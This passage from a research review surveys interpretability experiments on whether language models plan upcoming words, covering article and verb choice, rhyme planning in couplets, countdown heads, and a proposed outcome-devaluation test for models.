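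Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest models never chose "an". Recall for "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 only at 14B. In the verb task, all the models could produce "are", but the 4B model produced "is" slightly less often than chance, and only the models from 8B upwards produced it perfectly. In the Spanish task, recall for "la" improved with size but never exceeded 0.6, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

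The small models could work out how many dogs were left, but they did not use this number in time to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B model, by contrast, tended to write "1" after a mistaken "is" even when more dogs remained, so the verb influenced the number.

### Removing and amplifying "accountant"

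To see how the 14B model chose "an", the researchers traced its transcoder features. The prompt began with a complete example about a biologist, followed by the unfinished sentence about financial records. At the final "is", features for "accountant" were active, and they increased the activity of other features that raise the probability of "an". The accountant features are also active when the model reads about accountants, so they are not specific to planning.

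The researchers then looked for planning features in every sentence, using fixed criteria. A feature had to be active at the last token, and either promote the planned word (or its beginning) or have that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They ran two tests:

- Where a model had chosen correctly, they set the planning features to zero.
- Where it had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features' activity by five.

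Removing the features made "an" less likely in the sentences that required it, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Amplifying random features did not make it more likely. The features therefore help cause the choice, so they satisfy the second part of the definition as well as the first.

Neither test had much effect on sentences that required "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model needs the planning features mainly when the correct article differs from the one it would usually write. If it would write "a" anyway, information about "bookkeeper" makes little difference. A model can therefore represent the coming noun in both kinds of sentence but depend on that representation only when the sentence requires "an". So a correct "a" is poor evidence of planning, even in a model that plans for "an".

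Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article without it. These models had far fewer active planning features in the sentences they got wrong than in those they got right. They seem to already have the later part of the mechanism, from the noun to the article, but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough. The two smallest models rarely had any active planning features.

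The accountant features might instead raise the score of "an" directly, because the direction they add to the network's activity happens to resemble the direction for "an". To check this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. Removing them then did less harm, and amplifying them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

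A further test supports this but also shows that the mechanism is limited. When the researchers amplified the planning features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" directly before it. The planned noun seems to affect the article mainly when the model was already going to write one.

The models also had planning features for Chinese measure words, which stand between a number and a noun and have to suit the noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The researchers wrote ten sentences and replaced the planning features in one with those from another. The largest model then produced the other sentence's measure word 52% of the time, compared with 20% for the smallest. About half of the effect remained when the researchers held the other features fixed, and some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so the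 simpler explanation may account for more of the effect here.

### Whether "an accountant" is one unit

One possible objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single word that takes more than one token, so writing "an" would just start that word and involve no separate decision to prepare for a noun. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left". The same models have features for "1" that promote "is", and removing or amplifying those features changes the verb.

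Their reply counts against the idea of stored phrases, but in the verb task a model could still use the number of dogs left, a fact about the situation, to choose "is" without preparing to write "1". Similarly, the features in the sentence about financial records could represent the person's job rather than a planned word. Hanna and Ameisen's definition would still count these cases as planning, as long as the representation causes both words.

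Another result from the same study counts against the single-unit explanation. When the researchers supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time. If the models had stored only the complete phrase "an accountant", they should have switched to another noun more often after "a".

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) suggests how the noun might control the article. It identifies a direction in a model's activations that represents a word's first sound, and finds that a word's component along this direction affects whether the model chooses "a" or "an". The paper hypothesizes that the model anticipates the coming word and picks the article to match that word's first sound. If so, the model applies a general rule and does not need to store which article goes with each noun.

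### Couplets

In all three tasks, the planned word comes almost immediately. Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance. Researchers at Anthropic had already reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets, written by the 32B Qwen-3 model, and had each model write the second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

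In one of the 14B model's couplets, "Fury burns where calm once stayed" is followed by "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The researchers found that the model did most of the computation for this rhyme late in the second line. About halfway through that line, features that indicate the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represented the sound of "stayed". The model copied this sound information forward, which eventually raised the probability of "laid".

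Interventions supported this account. Amplifying the features for an approaching line end made most of the models rhyme more than two words early. Suppressing them in couplets that the models had originally rhymed reduced the share of rhymes to below 20% in the larger models.

Researchers tested for planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and adding those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below their normal rate of rhyming. This is forward planning, since an early representation determined the sound of a much later word.

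Backward planning would require the model to write a line that suits the new rhyme. Suppose the intervention changes the rhyme from "stayed" to "light". If the model plans for a word like "night", that word should fit the end of its new line more easily than the end of its original line. The researchers removed the last word from both lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines. Without steering, the models finished even the new lines with the old rhyme about 60% of the time.

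The intervention changed the words in between, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them earlier than random variation in the model's output did. But the changes did not make the new rhyme noticeably easier to reach. The test may miss some preparation, because many lines can end in several ways and need little setting up. The results for the two larger models slightly favour backward planning. Still, there is no clear evidence that these models build a line around its last word.

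### Planning a phrase in a story

A few of the 14B model's couplets seemed to involve planning over a shorter distance. In a line ending "in the night", for example, a feature promoting "night" was active before the model wrote the word. Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories that gave no reason to use the promoted word. They counted an attempt as successful if the model wrote the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

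In one story, a girl went for a walk and saw a cat. The model normally wrote that she began to follow it, but with the "night" feature amplified, it wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature led to phrases such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models succeeded more often, but even the 14B model succeeded in only about 10% of the examples. In many of the failures, the word never appeared, or it appeared where it made no sense.

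Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models prepare for a word by promoting common phrases that end in it. This would explain "in the night" even if the models have no general ability to work backwards from a goal. The single-unit objection is also harder to dismiss here than for articles, because "in the night" is a familiar phrase. The researchers describe their uncertainty as "rather high", partly because they had to judge by hand whether the words before the target had adapted to it.

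### Counting down to a chosen word

A user can also specify the last word of a sentence. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama 3.1 70B instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." The model almost always got the length right for sentences of up to ten words. At 24 words, its median error was still less than four words.

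To find out how the model kept count, they paired prompts that asked for the same last word but different sentence lengths. At the token "-word" in "10-word", they copied activations from the prompt for the shorter sentence into the run for the longer one. The model then became much more likely to write the last word at the earlier position. Copying had this effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 but not later, so some component around layer 18 must read the length and pass it on.

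Three attention heads in that layer took much more from the "-word" token than the others did. One was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third right at the end. Their combined output rose as the end approached, and the researchers call them countdown heads. The heads compare the target length with the current position. The network represents both as points along similar curves, arranged so that each position matches the length equal to it. A head can therefore detect the end of the sentence by this match, without subtracting one number from the other.

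The same heads were active in many other texts with a fixed length, including tweets, haikus, DNA sequences and the cells of tables. These texts often did not state the length. When a prompt contained several random strings of equal length, the model stored that length at the mark that closed each string. Replacing the activity there changed where the model predicted the next string would end. Earlier work had found the same arrangement of curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to break lines at the right width.

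The countdown heads meet a condition that the counting-in-twos example does not, because they track the distance to a specific later point and the length information they read helps determine what the model writes there. But they only show how the model times the word "telescope". The patching experiment used only pairs in which the model had written the same words up to the point where the shorter sentence would end, so it cannot show whether the model had chosen those words to make "telescope" fit. A ten-word sentence that ends naturally in "telescope" needs some preparation of this kind, and the countdown heads may supply part of it by indicating how much of the sentence is left.

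### Why the models plan in some tasks and not others

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that their models learned to plan piecemeal. The mechanisms share a general pattern, in which features for a later word activate features for an earlier one, but the connections are specific to each task. The connection from "accountant" to "an" does not help the model write a line of verse. Each connection uses some of the network's capacity, so training will favour it only if it reduces the loss enough to justify that use.

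Articles are a good case for learning such a connection because they occur constantly and the noun is often easy to guess from the text. Couplets are rarer, and a model can often rhyme just by picking a word with the right sound at the end of the line. Larger models have more capacity left for less common cases, which would explain why planning increases with size. The growing gap between ordinary and myopic training in the Pythia models fits this explanation.

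A comparison within the Qwen-3 family also supports the view that planning is not a single general ability, which should have made one version better at both tasks. The base models, which have had only the first stage of training, were slightly better than the instruction-tuned versions at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is" in the verb task, although they could do the subtraction. The article task resembles ordinary text, whereas the verb task resembles the mathematics that instruction tuning emphasises.

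All of this evidence comes from one family of models, and the researchers did not vary the training data. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer couplets and see whether backward planning for rhymes appears sooner in the models trained on more couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may also reduce the pressure to plan, because it supplies the correct article even when the model fails to predict it. They expect stronger pressure in reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own words and a bad choice can spoil the rest of the answer.

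## Whether models pick a rhyme before writing the line

Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhymes that Qwen-3 models wrote, but found no clear evidence that the models build a line around its last word. A year earlier, researchers at Anthropic had reported this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other groups have since tried to reproduce the finding on open models and disagree about how much of it holds.

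### The carrot and the rabbit

The Anthropic researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise this by writing a sensible line about hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. The researchers expected improvisation.

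"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the features behind "rabbit" with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several later layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, had activated features for the rhyming sound, which then activated these word features. The "rabbit" features later promoted "rabbit" as the final word.

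To find out where these features mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", a line that suited the other candidate, "habit". The same representation therefore influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires.

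The researchers injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into the model Haiku in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, the first line ended in "light", and Haiku originally ended the next line in "night". With the "green" feature injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead.

The 70% figure is based only on the last word of each line, and some of the successful lines needed little preparation for that word. One ends "helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted. The evidence that Haiku restructures a line to reach its last word comes mainly from a few examples, although the researchers sampled 500 versions of the line per intervention for these. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some features or because Haiku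 does not always plan.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a method that turns a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to describe the activity at a token, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. On a simple couplet, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, planned in advance to end on "rabbit". Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but does not directly reward them for being true. Like a probe result, this does not establish that the plan shaped the line.

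### Steering 23 open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Haiku, and training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute. Maar and colleagues therefore used a simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", they used 85 first lines to find steering directions and 20 for testing. To steer from one family to another, they took the difference between the two families' average activity, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. They chose the position and layer that worked best.

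In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing" and the model normally continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "light" rhyme family, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the models produced the target rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. Only the models that were worst at rhyming, including the base version of the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, did so much less often.

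To test whether the earlier words in a line set up its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. A reader who has never seen the first line might still finish "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light." In every model, the completions belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other families appeared. For lines written under steering, the completions belonged to the target family at a similar rate.

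A shared topic could explain part of this result. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and so are the second lines, which makes "light" or "bright" a likely ending even if the model doesn't use the rhyme until the last word. Steering partly controls for this because the first line then comes from a different rhyme family. But the steering direction is an average over many lines, so it may encode some of their typical meaning as well as their sound.

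Maar and colleagues also tested question answering. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered the models towards one noun near the end of a question about the other. The models then gave the noun they were steered towards more often, and the balance of "a" and "an" shifted accordingly in all 23 models. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested, starting from one billion parameters.

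This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen, whose two smallest Qwen-3 models never chose "an". But Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model picks the right article, while Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changes how often it picks each one. Maar and colleagues also began their prompts with two worked examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which showed the model that both articles were possible. In a small model, the upcoming noun may influence the article, but too weakly for the model to choose correctly.

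In a smaller experiment, Gemma 3 27B had to complete "Now there" after a question about seven keys, four of which were lost. The normal continuation is "are 3". When the researchers steered the model's internal activity at the question mark towards an answer of one, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. This prompt was one of the more successful, and over the whole test steering changed the number only occasionally.

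### A remembered sound or a planned word

Steering a rhyme at the last word of the first line doesn't show whether the model planned the rhyme if the only evidence is how the next line ends. Suppose the word is "fright", and researchers change the model's activations there to resemble those for "fear". The model then ends the next line with "appear". This could happen because the model planned "appear" from the start, or because it wrote most of the line without choosing a rhyme and then looked back for the sound it had to match. Both processes depend on the word that the researchers changed.

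The layers where steering worked also suggest that it changed the cue. When Maar and colleagues steered at the last word, they usually succeeded in the lower layers, where the activity probably still represents mostly the word itself. Consistent with this, Hanna and Ameisen found that their models attended to the first line only near the end of the second.

Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme information. They replaced only these heads' outputs with their outputs from a steered run, and tested four couplets at the point where the steered and unsteered lines diverged. This recovered between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on which continuation the model preferred. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they make a significant difference only at certain points, usually late in the second line.

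One of these couplets begins with a line about a house of "reddish brick". The second line normally ends in "every trick", but under steering it ends in "sun and rain". Steering therefore changed the model's word choice by "sun", two words before the rhyme. This is backward planning, since "sun and" prepares for "rain". But a model can do this by looking back at earlier text when only a few words of the line remain, without having picked "rain" before starting the line.

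The cue objection applies less to the experiments on choosing between "a" and "an". A model needs information about the answer to choose the right article, so retaining information about the question is not enough unless the model has learned to connect the question directly with the article.

The objection also does not easily explain the "green" lines in the Anthropic study. If the injected feature had only replaced the sound to be matched, Haiku should have ended its lines with words like "seen". Instead, it ended them with "green", which did not rhyme with anything in the poem. In one of the published "rabbit" examples, the line ends in "hare", so the feature seems to have represented the word's meaning as well as its sound.

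### Which models use the line break

The line break comes after the cue, so intervening there is more informative. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes strongly at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* uses probes and activation patching to examine the same position in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

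The researchers first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word a model would write, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, similar probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, the probes did much better, and in the largest model of each family they were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this accuracy gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to eight billion parameters, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

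The patching experiment used five pairs of prompts that differed in one rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". Each patch copied the activity at one token and layer from one prompt into the other, and the experiment measured how often the model switched to the other rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and redirected 63% of the rhymes at layer 33. With only five pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%.

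None of the other 13 models behaved like this. Even patching every layer at the line break changed at most 7% of their rhymes. In Llama-3.1-70B it changed 2%, while patching the rhyme word changed 75%. A probe can read information about the rhyme at the line break in Llama and Qwen3-32B, but the models do not appear to use it there.

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads do most of the copying of information from the rhyme word to the line break. At the line break, three of them direct about 95% or more of their attention to the rhyme word. To isolate this route, the researchers patched the rhyme word, recorded what the heads then sent to the line break, and inserted only that into an otherwise normal run. This changed 57% of the rhymes, which was about 90% of the effect of patching all the activity at the line break. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

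The result identifies where Gemma-3-27B gets the rhyme from, but the heads might only be moving the cue. After the transfer, the line break could encode that the next line should rhyme with "fear" without encoding a particular word. Maar and colleagues found a feature of this kind in Gemma 2 9B. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when the couplet is finished. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break.

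The patching prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers measured only how the line ended, not whether the other words the model wrote led up to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues did measure this, and in both Gemma models their regeneration test gave similar results whether they steered at the line break or at the last word.

When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, the model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme fairly well, provided that those tokens could attend to the last word of the first line. It also did fairly well when they could attend to the line break but not the last word. It failed when they could attend to neither, and prepared best when they could attend to both.

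### A replication that turned out to be something else

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's experiment with open transcoders on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is his term for an early commitment that later layers sustain and never correct. Gemma 2 2B did not rhyme when given a single line, so he used four-line poems and left only the last word for the model to write. In one poem, the third line is "She wandered in the dark about" and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage".

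He suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", again one token at a time. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when he intervened at the last token of the prompt, but stayed near 0.00000005 when he intervened anywhere else. The graph has a single sharp peak, like the one for Haiku, and the first version of the paper presented this as a replication.

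But the peak in Haiku is at the line break, before the model has written any of the line, while in Jacopin's poems it is at the token immediately before the rhyme. At that token, a feature that promotes "around" can simply make it the next word, so a model that improvises would react in the same way.

Jacopin's July 2026 revision lists six changes. He now calls the last token a "commitment site" and states that the line break has no causal effect in these models. Features had seemed active at the last token only because his software read the network's activity from the wrong point in each layer. He also withdrew a claim to be first and limited several general conclusions to the models and methods he had tested. He now presents the idea that planning requires more than 16 layers as a hypothesis, because it rests on a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways. The remaining changes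 correct citations, relabel some numbers and define "prolepsis" more carefully.

Jacopin had also tried six methods that do not use this kind of transcoder steering, including averaged directions and activation patching, and none produced the rhyme he aimed for. Maar and colleagues succeeded with averaged directions in similar models, but they intervened at the end of a couplet's first line, whereas Jacopin intervened just before the final word, when the model may already have read the cue. His failures are therefore weak evidence that only transcoders can reveal how a model plans a rhyme.

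### Six words later

In September 2026, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* tested the line break more thoroughly. The study covers four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six open transcoders, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. It divides Anthropic's result into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and a plan for the rhyme is present there.

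Only the claim about a single position held up. The effective position was the last token of the prompt in six of the seven combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Random directions often had their largest effect at the last token too, so the location provides little evidence about planning. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. A survey of every active feature also found no concentration of rhyme-related features at the line break.

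These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had no line left to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems after the third line, steered at the line break and had the models write the whole fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines. With one of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, the injected word appeared at the start of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme about six words later hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word and still rhymes with "about".

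On a simple count, the number of these lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 with steering. But some of the 38 just repeated the word from the beginning of the line. After Jacopin excluded every line that contained the injected word, the count was 17 without steering and zero with it. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but the simple count does not clearly show redirection either.

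Jacopin may have injected the wrong features to test for planning. He searched for features by the words they promote in the output, so he mostly found ones that make a model output a word immediately. The Anthropic researchers worked backwards from a finished line and found features that were already active at the line break. Injecting a feature that promotes "around" might well make it the next word, whether or not the model can also plan with other features. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the word appeared in only one of 180 lines after the injection.

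Activation patching avoids this difficulty because it does not require choosing features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied all the activity at the line break, in every layer, from one to the other. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for the test. It gave the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and in 4 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It gave its original rhyme in 384 lines with patching and in 357 without. If the line break had held the plan for these rhymes, patching should have changed most of them.

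The activity at the line break differed between the paired poems, so it contained some information about the word before it. But as with Llama-3.1-70B, the model seems not to have used that information for the rhyme. The patch also left the rhyme word in place, so the model could still get the original sound from it. The experiment is good evidence against a plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, but it cannot rule out a plan that forms later in the line.

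Jacopin offers three possible explanations: the models are too small, their plans take a form his tools miss, or they improvise. He presents none of these as a finding and describes the line-break plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted. The patching result counts against a hidden plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, since patching would have transferred a plan in any form.

### Why the studies disagree

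The main results are easier to reconcile when they are sorted by where the researchers intervened and what they counted as success.

| Study | Model | Position changed | Method | Effect on the rhyme or answer | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Transcoder features | Line ended in the injected word 70% of the time | Prepared for the new word in published examples |
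| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Mostly the last word of the first line | Steering | Target rhyme about as common as normal rhymes in most models | Favoured the target rhyme |
| Maar and colleagues | The same 23 models | End of a question | Steering | Target answer more common | "A" or "an" changed to match |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 8B and 14B | End of the first line | Transcoder features | New rhyme about 40% of the time | Changed, but without clear preparation |
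| *Where's the Plan?* | Gemma-3-27B | Line break | Patching | 63% redirected at layer 33 | Not tested |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 13 other models | Line break | Patching | At most 7% redirected | Not tested |
| Jacopin, first study | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Token before the rhyme | Transcoder features | Injected word became likely | No words left to write |
| Jacopin, second study | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B | Line break | Transcoder features | No clear redirection | Injected word often opened the line in Gemma and Llama |
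| Jacopin, second study | Gemma 2 2B | Line break | Patching | 11 of 1,260 redirected, 4 without patching | First word occasionally changed |

Studies of small models largely agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues could not steer the models strongly there, patching had almost no effect in *Where's the Plan?*, and Jacopin obtained the same result with different poems. The dispute is mostly about whether steering at the last word of the first line reveals planning. The resulting rhyme is poor evidence because of the cue objection. The regeneration test is better evidence, but it measures whether the line favours a rhyme, not when the model picked one, so a model that begins preparing two words from the end can pass it.

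Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter comparison, which required the steered line to suit the new rhyme better than the original line did. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and compared the results with chance and with unsteered lines. Their test could therefore detect a slight preparation for the rhyme that would be too small to distinguish from noise in Hanna and Ameisen's.

Jacopin also reran part of the steering study on three models. Steering reduced the share of rhyming lines from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, but a weaker setting raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. He points out that the steering directions differ greatly in length between models, so the same multiplier may make a small change in one and a large change in another. However, he used a fixed layer about four fifths of the way through each network, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer,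 which at the last word was typically an early one. The choice of layer may account for much of the difference.

Model size does not fully explain these differences either. Planning measures generally improve with size, and Haiku is probably much larger than the models Jacopin tested. Yet Gemma 2 9B responds to steering at the line break, while Llama-3.1-70B barely responds to patching there. Something else about the Gemma models, perhaps their training or architecture, must contribute, but nobody has identified it.

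Gemma 3 27B is the open model that most resembles Haiku, because it uses the line break, and steering it there makes its next words favour the new rhyme. It is less clear that it picks a particular word. Maar and colleagues tested this by steering models at the line break towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme, so a change of sound alone could not favour one over the other. Steering changed the probability of a given ending by up to 50 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and up to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. However, they derived the steering direction from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so it may have conveyed a topic that made the word likely instead of the word itself.

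## What would show that a model chose an action by consulting its outcome

Even if a better experiment showed that Gemma 3 27B picks "night" before it starts a line, that would not show that the model considers where different openings would lead and chooses one on that basis. Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats and developed a test for it.

### Links and values

An agent that consults outcomes needs two kinds of information. It has to connect each possible action with an outcome, and it has to rate the outcomes. In a simple formal version, it gives each action $a$ the score

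$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

and picks the action with the highest score. Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $o$, and $V(o)$ is the outcome's current value. An agent that acts from habit instead has a stored strength $H(s,a)$ for each action in each situation $s$, which past rewards have built up.

The two agents can behave identically until something changes. If an outcome loses its value, $Q$ changes at once, while $H$ stays the same until the agent acts and experiences the result. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes two requirements for goal-directed behavior. The animal should respond to changes in what its action leads to (belief) and in how much it wants the result (desire).

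Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a related idea to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action, guaranteed to cause the same outcome, would be just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he had been sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

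### The outcome-devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and also gave them a different food that did not depend on pressing. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and a control group to dislike the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the researchers created the aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which made the rats ill.

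Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came out. Those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group. A later test confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong, so the illness alone could not explain the difference.

Withholding the food during the test is essential because rats that received pellets could have learned from experience that pressing the lever now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this food, and that this food was bad.

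Rats can fail the test after long training. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that they may keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat, and that about 360 pairings of the action with food can be enough to cause this. In one of Bouton's experiments, however, rats were still sensitive to the food's value after roughly 1,054 pairings. They could earn food only while a tone was on, and only about half of the tones brought any. When every tone brought food, pressing became a habit. Researchers cannot tell just by watching a well-trained rat whether its pressing is habitual or goal-directed.

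Sensitivity to value can also differ between the steps of one plan. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After a single pairing of sucrose with illness, the rats performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. The first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. A test of the last step of a plan may therefore reveal little about how the agent chose the first.

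Another test changes the link between action and outcome instead of the outcome's value. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments in which an animal starts receiving the food whether or not it presses the lever. A goal-directed animal then presses less, even though it still likes the food.

### Passing the test without looking ahead

An agent can respond to a change in value without tracing the consequences of its actions when it chooses. It may have a successor representation, which stores how often each later state tends to follow the current one. The value of state $s$ is then

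$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

where $M(s,s')$ is the stored prediction for state $s'$ and $R(s')$ is the current reward there. If a reward falls, the agent's choices can change at once. If a path now leads somewhere else, $M$ is out of date and the agent may choose wrongly.

*Predictive representations* (2024) points out that early devaluation studies changed only the rewards, so their results fit either mechanism. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) discusses an experiment that distinguished between them. People learned sequences of states that ended in sums of money. Some then saw new sums, and others saw new transitions to the final states. They adapted better to the new sums but also partly to the new transitions. A more elaborate successor representation can also produce this partial adaptation, so changing the transitions is a stricter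 test but not a conclusive one.

The table shows what four simple kinds of agent would do before they had experienced any new consequences:

| How the agent chooses | If an outcome's value changes | If an action leads somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Same choice | Same choice |
| A represented target triggers a learned action | New choice only if the target changes | Same choice |
| Stored predictions, combined with current values | New choice | Mostly the same choice |
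| Evaluation of each action's outcome at the time | New choice | New choice |

An agent with stored predictions still consults outcomes in a reasonable sense, because it connects actions with outcomes and uses the outcomes' current values. It doesn't work out the consequences again each time it chooses.

### A version for language models

*Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals* describes a version of the test for people that doesn't involve making them ill. Participants learn which item they get by tilting a vending machine left or right, and must correctly answer six questions in a row about which side gives which item. The researchers then tell them that one item is now worth fewer credits, and let them choose without showing them the results.

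A similar experiment on a language model could use a game in which "left" earns apples and "right" earns pears. Researchers would fine-tune the model while both fruits are worth ten points. A new prompt would then state that one fruit now costs ten points, without mentioning left or right, and the model would have to choose immediately. The effect of devaluation is

$$D = P(\text{left} \mid \text{pears devalued}) - P(\text{left} \mid \text{apples devalued})$$

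A value near 0 would suggest a habit, and a value near 1 would show that the choice depends on what the model gets for choosing each side. To test the link between side and fruit, the experimenter would also tell the model in some prompts that the fruits had switched sides. A model that relied on the old link would choose the wrong side.

A result near 0 would need checking. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that several studies mistook goal-directed people for habitual ones. Those studies let participants eat a food until they were full, but some participants still wanted to earn more of it. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues made the devalued outcome cost money instead, far fewer people seemed to act from habit, and those who did had often misunderstood the instructions. Researchers testing a language model should likewise ask it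 separately which fruit it prefers now and which side earns apples.

A model might answer both questions correctly but be unable to combine the answers in one forward pass. Balesni and colleagues found this kind of failure in models that had learned two facts separately. Putting both facts in the prompt would make them easier to combine, but the model would then have no trained habit to overcome.

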